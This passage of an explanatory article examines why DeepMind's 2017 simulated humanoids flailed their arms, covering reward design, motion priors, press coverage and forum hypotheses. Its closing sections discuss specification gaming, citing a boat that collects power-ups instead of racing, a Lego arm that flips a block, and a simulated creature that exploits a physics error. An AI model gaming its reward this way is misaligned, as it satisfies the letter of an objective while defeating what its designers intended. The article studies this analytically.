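The timing of the feedback matters as well. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behaviour, because it reached situations that the reward network had not been trained to score. In the video game Pong, it avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies. For a humanoid, people would have to keep giving feedback as the gait developed, since they can't reject a posture that the policy hasn't produced yet.

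None of the new behaviours involved a humanoid. Comparisons of two-second clips should be able to discourage a raised arm, which is easy to see, but a fault that appears only over several strides would be harder to correct. *Preference Transformer* (2023) illustrates this difficulty with the Hopper body, which learned double backflips from 300 comparisons, but only when the learned reward depended on earlier moments as well as the current one. A reward calculated from each moment separately could not reflect the number of rotations.

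### What the human style costs

The most obvious drawback of motion capture is the need for recordings. DeepMimic used half a second to five seconds of motion per skill, but someone had to process each clip by hand and fit it to the simulated body. AMP's largest collection had about seven minutes of motion, in 56 clips of eight people. Training is also slow. DeepMimic often needed several days for each skill. Puppeteer's lower level took about 12 days to train on one graphics card, although it could then be used for every task.

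Recordings also limit what the policy can do. In one AMP experiment, humanoids trained with different recordings had the same reward for matching target speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, the humanoid reached 90% of the maximum return. With walking alone it reached 46%, because it never learned to run and could not keep up with the faster targets. With running alone it reached 63% and could not slow down enough. A policy can also copy just a few of the movements in a large collection and ignore others that would suit the task better.

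Policies trained on motion capture can depart from the recordings to some extent. A humanoid trained with AMP learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards so that it could get up faster, although no recording showed this. DeepMimic adapted a single running clip to an obstacle course, but when it used a clip of walking on flat ground to teach a simulated robot to climb stairs, the robot's gait was still awkward.

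Imitation does not remove local optima either. When Peng and colleagues used AMP to train a humanoid to copy a front flip, it tended to shuffle forwards instead, because that avoided a fall.

A policy that produces human-like movement can still be robust. DeepMimic's runner stayed up after a forward push of 720 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of its 45 kg body by about 3.2 m/s, although it had never been pushed in training. Peng and colleagues suspect that exploration noise during training made the policy robust. If so, the noise helped, even if it can also make movement look worse.

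### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use motion priors on full-size robots as well as animated characters. *RuN* (2025) traces the change from DeepMimic and AMP to generative motion priors. These replace the discriminator with a model of human movement that generates a reference motion at each step, which gives the policy more detailed guidance than a single score.

Recent results also suggest using human style selectively. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a physical humanoid trained to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. Motion priors helped with regular, stability-oriented gaits, but the paper recommends weakening or removing them for highly dynamic movements. Some robots are trained without recordings. Peng and colleagues' Unitree G1 policy, for example, rewarded coordinated arm swing and had a handwritten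 term for keeping the supporting knee straight.

Looking natural and balancing well are partly separate goals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, point out that ordinary motion priors compare positions and velocities but do not directly control momentum or contact forces. They instead trained a discriminator on momentum and contact forces, using calculated reference movements. Their policy withstood pushes about 17% stronger than AMP did at the same success rate, and it recovered in roughly half the time.

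Imitation does not necessarily reproduce human mechanics, either. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) covers 28 walking speeds and a humanoid trained with reinforcement and imitation learning, whose gait diverged from the human one. The researchers also complain that reward tuning still relies on experience because there is no standard measure of a robot's gait.

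Robots can now learn a style of movement from fewer human comparisons. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes reward functions for a four-legged robot and people rank the resulting movements. As few as four queries were enough. The method combines language with rankings because people struggle to describe differences between gaits in words but can compare them by sight. Other groups replace the human judge with an AI model. *MAPL* (2026) cautions that judgements from image-based models remain expensive and can miss details such as exact speed, since a single frame contains little information about motion.

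Arm swing has even become an adjustable setting. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), researchers trained a G1 humanoid with the reward

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{heading}} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k r_k$$

The five style terms cover energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. Their weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and change randomly between training episodes, so the policy learns to walk under many preferences. The arm-swing term measures how fast the shoulder rotates forwards and backwards. It does not require each arm to move with the opposite leg, so a vigorously pumping arm could also score well unless the motion prior or another term discouraged that.

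## How press and forums explained the 2017 videos

In July 2017, several outlets reported that DeepMind's flailing humanoid had taught itself to walk. Readers could easily have concluded that nobody had set any weights in its reward. By 2026, researchers could adjust a robot's arm swing by changing one such weight.

DeepMind's own announcement probably encouraged this. On 10 July, Heess and colleagues wrote that their simulated bodies had learned complex skills "without receiving specific instructions". They meant that nobody had described how to jump, turn or crouch, and in the same paragraph they gave the objective of moving forward without falling. Two days later, two sentences in the description of Tech Insider's *Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk* (2017) credited the AI with learning to walk, run, jump and climb "without any prior guidance" and called the result "as impressive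 as it is goofy", but mentioned no reward or goal. beSpacific, a law and technology site, reposted both sentences and attributed them to Business Insider. Cosmos' *Watch an artificial intelligence learn to walk* (2017) repeated them word for word on 18 July.

### Self-taught, funny and frightening

The claim that the AI had taught itself to move usually appeared alongside jokes about how it moved. In *Google's AI has taught itself some weird walking techniques in virtual space*, Neowin wrote that the humanoid used its legs well enough but ran "like a complete fist pumping idiot". Futurism called the results "often extremely funny". MacSurfer, a news aggregator, carried an article that described everything in the video as self-taught and gave it as an example of research that is "unavoidably weird and funny".

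Neowin also described a clip in which the humanoid crossed a row of planks by dragging one foot and hopping sideways on the other while spinning its leading arm like a propeller. Jackson and Channon saw a benchmark humanoid drag itself on one leg and pump an arm, which they thought provided momentum. DeepMind's humanoid may have used its arm in a similar way, but a news writer's impression of a clip is weak evidence about mechanics.

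Writers who called the video frightening were mostly joking too. In the Daily Dot article *Google DeepMind's terrifying AI learned how to walk on its own*, Tracy described the video as equally hilarious and terrifying and reassured readers that DeepMind was working to prevent a "robot takeover". New Rising Media's *Google DeepMind AI Learns Parkour* used the phrase "Adorably Terrifying" and compared the figure to an inflatable tube man. Neither article identified anything dangerous about the gait.

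SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind is teaching an AI how to walk* (2017) summarised all three DeepMind papers, including the one on motion capture, but did not mention the arms. The articles cited in this section are not a representative sample of the press, and some borrowed from others. Neowin, for example, credits The Verge as a source.

### Who chose the objective?

Most of the articles mentioned an objective, even under headlines about self-teaching. For example, Edmond's World Economic Forum article, *These robots are teaching themselves to walk, run and jump*, repeated the phrase about prior guidance but also explained that the simulations had high-level objectives. The most detailed account of the reward is in *Google DeepMind AI learns to creatively move around obstacles*, a news report reproduced on downes.ca.

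| Report | What readers learn about the objective |
|---|---|
| Tech Insider, beSpacific, Cosmos | Nothing |
| Scroll.in | The bodies learned to go from point A to point B |
| SiliconANGLE | DeepMind set a simple goal such as "move forward" |
| Edmond | The bodies had high-level objectives, such as moving forward without falling |
| Futurism | The bodies had "a drive to continue moving forward" |
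| MacSurfer | Programmers provided sensors and an incentive to move forward |
| Neowin | The team rewarded progress, but no particular use of the legs |
| Tracy | Simple reward signals encouraged the bodies to finish the course |
| New Rising Media | The reward was for getting further along the course |
| MobileSyrup | Faster movement earned more reward |
| downes.ca | Faster movement earned more reward, with extra incentives and penalties |

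The Tech Insider description gave readers no reason to think that a person chose the objective. They might assume that the AI decided to walk and then decided how, and so see the raised arms as its own preference. Futurism mentioned the objective, but described it as a "drive" inside the simulated body instead of a formula that DeepMind's researchers had written. Even Neowin, which explained the incentive, wrote that the AI "had very different ideas to us" about arms. An arm movement that hardly affects the reward may not reflect anything as definite as an idea.

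Readers of the more technical reports could make a different mistake and conclude that the humanoid flailed because flailing worked best. downes.ca, for example, quoted a claim that the most efficient solution often "isn't exactly natural looking". DeepMind's results don't support this conclusion, since some of its better-looking humanoids also performed well. In addition, faster movement earned more reward only up to the formula's speed cap.

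### "There's no fuel expended"

The MetaFilter thread opened with the question of why the humanoid learned to wave its arms when human runners keep theirs close to the body. Over the next day, commenters proposed most of the explanations that later experiments can help to test. They were a small, self-selected group, and one admitted to knowing "next to nothing about machine learning", so the thread is more useful as a list of hypotheses than as a measure of public opinion.

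The first and most popular answer in the thread was that DeepMind had forgotten to make arm-waving tiring. Another commenter wrote that there was "no fuel expended or exhaustion" in the simulation. Someone on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wanted an "energy constraint" to make the gait look less like Monty Python, according to HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk*. Science Space & Robots also thought holding the arms overhead would not be very energy efficient.

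DeepMind's reward penalised torque, but only weakly, and it left out fatigue. The claim that effort went unpenalised is therefore slightly wrong.

A heavier penalty on effort might have reduced the flailing, but it would not necessarily have produced a human arm swing. The simulated walkers with heavier penalties barely swung their arms.

The next day, the MetaFilter commenter who had first blamed fatigue pointed out that human sprinters don't wave their arms like that either, so avoiding tiredness is probably not the only reason people keep their arms in. This is a fair point, because a sprint ends before a raised arm would become very tired. The commenter also asked whether DeepMind was optimising for speed. It was, but only up to 4 m/s, well below a sprinter's speed.

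Another Hacker News commenter recommended a 2013 video of simulated walkers that moved much more smoothly, and credited the walkers' simulated muscles and nerves. The later studies of muscle-driven models support this explanation better for legs than for arms.

### Air, balance and bumpers

Two MetaFilter commenters suggested that the simulator left out air resistance. This is easy to check with a rough calculation. The drag on an arm is

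$$F=\tfrac12\,\rho\,C\,A\,v^2$$

where $\rho$ is the density of air, $C$ is a shape factor, $A$ is the area facing the wind and $v$ is the speed. With a density of 1.2 kg/m³, a shape factor of 1, an area of 0.05 m² and a speed of 4 m/s, the drag is about half a newton. If it acts 0.3 metres from the shoulder, the resulting torque is 0.14 newton-metres. The shoulder motor in DeepMind's later humanoid model can produce 20, so the drag would use less than 1% of its strength. Even if the arm whipped forward at twice the running speed, the figure would be below 3%. Whether or not DeepMind simulated the air, it is a poor explanation for the arms.

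Balance is a much better candidate explanation. One commenter thought the humanoid used its arms "for balance a lot", and another suspected that people make many of the same adjustments unseen, with muscles inside the body. The benchmark humanoid has no ankle motors, so it may have to use its arms or trunk for corrections that a person would make at the foot. But without a test of DeepMind's humanoid with its arms locked, this explanation remains only plausible.

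A third suggestion was that the arms worked like whiskers or bumpers and helped the humanoid deal with walls. The humanoid had no contact sensors in its hands, so the arms can't have worked well as whiskers. It could still have used an arm to fend off a wall, but this would explain the flailing only on courses with walls, not over gaps or on open ground.

One commenter doubted that the humanoid was using its arms at all, and thought it had mostly learned to use its legs while its limp arms followed the body. That may be true of some of the swinging, but a limp arm would not normally stay overhead. The commenter also cited DeepMind's planar walker, which had no arms, but that was a different body with different motors, so it does not show that the humanoid's training ignored the arms.

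### A leftover habit or a local optimum

The commenter who mentioned balance also guessed that the flapping was a "long-since vestigial strategy" that training had not yet removed. This is consistent with PPO, which can reinforce movements that merely accompanied early successes. If the guess is right, locking the arms should hurt performance more early in training than late, and the flapping should slowly fade with further training. Researchers could check this by testing copies of the policy saved during training, but DeepMind published no such comparison.

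The most careful explanation in the thread came from a commenter who had simulated molecules on a supercomputer in the late 1980s. When a molecule happened to reach a slightly more stable shape, the program would keep improving that shape, even if a quite different one was more stable overall. The commenter suggested that the humanoid might similarly have happened on a way of flailing that helped a little and then become "the best flailing-arm runner possible", even though running with its arms held in would eventually have been better.

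DeepMind's researchers also suggested that the flailing came from local optima, but their published results don't show whether the flailing humanoids scored worse than the ordinary ones, as they would have if this explanation were right.

The former molecular modeller also proposed a remedy, which was to go back to an earlier decision, deliberately choose a less favoured option, and see how far it could be improved. Another commenter replied that this was simulated annealing and that stochastic gradient descent was a related method. The first half of that is roughly right. Simulated annealing accepts a change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability

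$$P=e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and gradually falls. Early on, the search can therefore walk downhill and leave a mediocre solution behind. Stochastic gradient descent, which PPO uses to update its network, follows a noisy estimate of the uphill direction. The noise may carry it across a small dip, but the method does not set out to accept worse solutions, so it provides much less protection against a bad gait.

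According to a further reply, the training looked ahead in simulation before each decision, and DeepMind trained many models in parallel with different random seeds. Both claims were wrong, and they made the method sound better at escaping such traps than it was. The parallel workers all trained a single policy, and the method was model-free, meaning that it learned from experience without planning ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) contrasts the DeepMind humanoids with simulated bodies from 2012 that did plan ahead, using the physics simulator to work out good actions almost in real time. Irpan thinks the 2012 behaviours "compare well" with DeepMind's, although they required no training.

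### How later writers used the videos

In July 2018, a year after the videos came out, a Hacker News commenter used one of them to argue that "the difficult part is developing the reward function", because this kind of training tries random things until that function gives positive feedback. The commenter credited evolution with building a good reward function into people, partly through pain. The original MetaFilter thread had made a similar complaint about missing knee pain, but the Hacker News comment correctly treated pain as part of the reward.

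Irpan's essay, an influential critique of deep reinforcement learning by a Google researcher, has a long section on badly specified rewards but doesn't use the flailing humanoids as an example. Irpan cites them instead for the amount of computation their training took, which he puts at 6,400 processor hours (64 workers for 100 hours, assuming one processor each). He also calls the results "super cool", says he was surprised that the method could learn such gaits, and takes them as evidence that harder environments can make learning easier.

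Irpan's example of a misspecified reward is a boat-racing game in which the boat collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He distinguishes such cases from local optima, which he considers much more common. His main example of a local optimum is HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner that learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that one big push produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once it was backflipping consistently, learning to wriggle forward on its back was easier than learning to get up and run. This explanation is nearly the same as the one about molecules, but it gives a more complete sequence of steps.

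Simulated bodies similar to the humanoids appear in the literature on specification gaming. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) published a list of cases in which AI systems satisfied an objective in unintended ways. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has an entry called "Running gaits", about a simulated body with muscles and bones that learned hopping, "pigeon jumps" and diving to increase its reward. The example comes from a 2017 competition that Kidziński and colleagues described in 2018. Other entries on movement involve errors in the simulated physics, such as a creature that pushed one leg through the other and slid along the ground. The "Running gaits" entry doesn't depend on such an error, so the list can include gaits that are merely strange.

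*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's main article on the subject, also features an odd walker, the sliding creature made by the video producer Code Bullet. Its text never mentions DeepMind's own humanoids. In a 2022 article promoting motion capture, DeepMind called those humanoids' movements "unnatural (albeit amusing)" and blamed trial and error without prior knowledge, but did not discuss the reward.

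The explanation that best matches the flailing arms came from a comic talk, Shane's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* (2019). Shane showed an AI whose job was to move fast, and explained that it produced "somersaulting and silly walks" because nobody had told it to face forward or not to use its arms. She does not name the researchers behind the clip, so it may not be DeepMind's. Her account fits the sideways runners on the Humanoid benchmark well, since their reward formula ignores which way the chest points.

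### Is an odd gait specification gaming?

Whether a behavior counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended as well as on the reward, and one can reasonably argue either way about DeepMind's humanoid.

The best argument for calling it gaming is that omissions from a reward are a common cause of gaming. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. The need to keep the block the right way up was so obvious that the designers did not think to specify it. Someone who wants a humanoid to run like a person, but rewards only its progress, has made a similar omission. DeepMind did ask for "flexible and natural" behaviour in its announcement, and the "Running gaits" entry shows that people who collect examples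 of gaming are willing to include odd ways of running.

DeepMind's humanoid, however, did cross the obstacle course, whereas the Lego arm never stacked the blocks and the boat never finished the race. The phrase "flexible and natural" also applied to the companion paper on imitating people. In the obstacle-course paper, Heess and colleagues aimed for robust skills, and a raised arm is not evidence that they failed.

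Irpan uses the related term "reward hacking" even more narrowly. To him it suggests a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. There is no evidence that flailing earned more than ordinary running. If the two earned the same, there was no loophole to exploit, and "underspecification" is the better term.

The purpose of the work also matters. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out that a loophole matters a lot to someone who wants blocks stacked, but need not matter to a researcher testing a learning algorithm. So the same arm movement could be harmless in DeepMind's 2017 experiment but a failure in a robot or an animated film. This helps explain why DeepMind's later complaint, which was about robotics, was much harsher than its original one.

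*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper about rewards that stand in for what people really want, addresses the more precise question of when optimising such a proxy could lead to worse behaviour. If people want natural movement, an example would be a stage of training in which the return rises while the movement becomes less human. DeepMind's humanoid began by twitching and falling over, so training as a whole probably made it look more human, even with the flailing. A particular stage could still have made its movement look less human, for instance if its arms moved little in an early gait but flailed in a later, faster one.

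Hansen and colleagues' comparison of two humanoid controllers contains plausible examples of both gaming and underspecification. On the stairs task, one humanoid earned a higher return by rolling up the stairs, which a person who wanted a natural climb could fairly call gaming. On the other four tasks, the returns were similar and only the style differed, which looks like underspecification.

The distinction has a practical consequence for anyone who wants to correct the gait. Let $R_{\text{odd}}$ and $R_{\text{ord}}$ be the average reward per step for an odd gait and an ordinary one, and let $S$ be a style score that researchers add with weight $w$. The ordinary gait then earns more in total when

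$$w\,(S_{\text{ord}}-S_{\text{odd}})>R_{\text{odd}}-R_{\text{ord}}$$

If the ordinary gait and the flail earn the same reward before a style score is added, any positive weight on that score is enough in principle to favor the ordinary gait, though a very small weight may be hard to learn from. If flailing lets the humanoid run 0.2 m/s faster while staying below DeepMind's speed cap, it earns roughly 0.2 points more per step. With a style score of 1 for the ordinary gait and 0 for the flail, the weight must then exceed about 0.2, and the humanoid gives up some speed.

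Researchers could use this to classify a gait by retraining the humanoid several times, raising $w$ slightly each time. If the arms come down at a low weight and the humanoid runs just as well, the original reward was underspecified. If they come down only at a high weight, and the humanoid slows or falls more often, the flailing was helping it keep its speed or balance.
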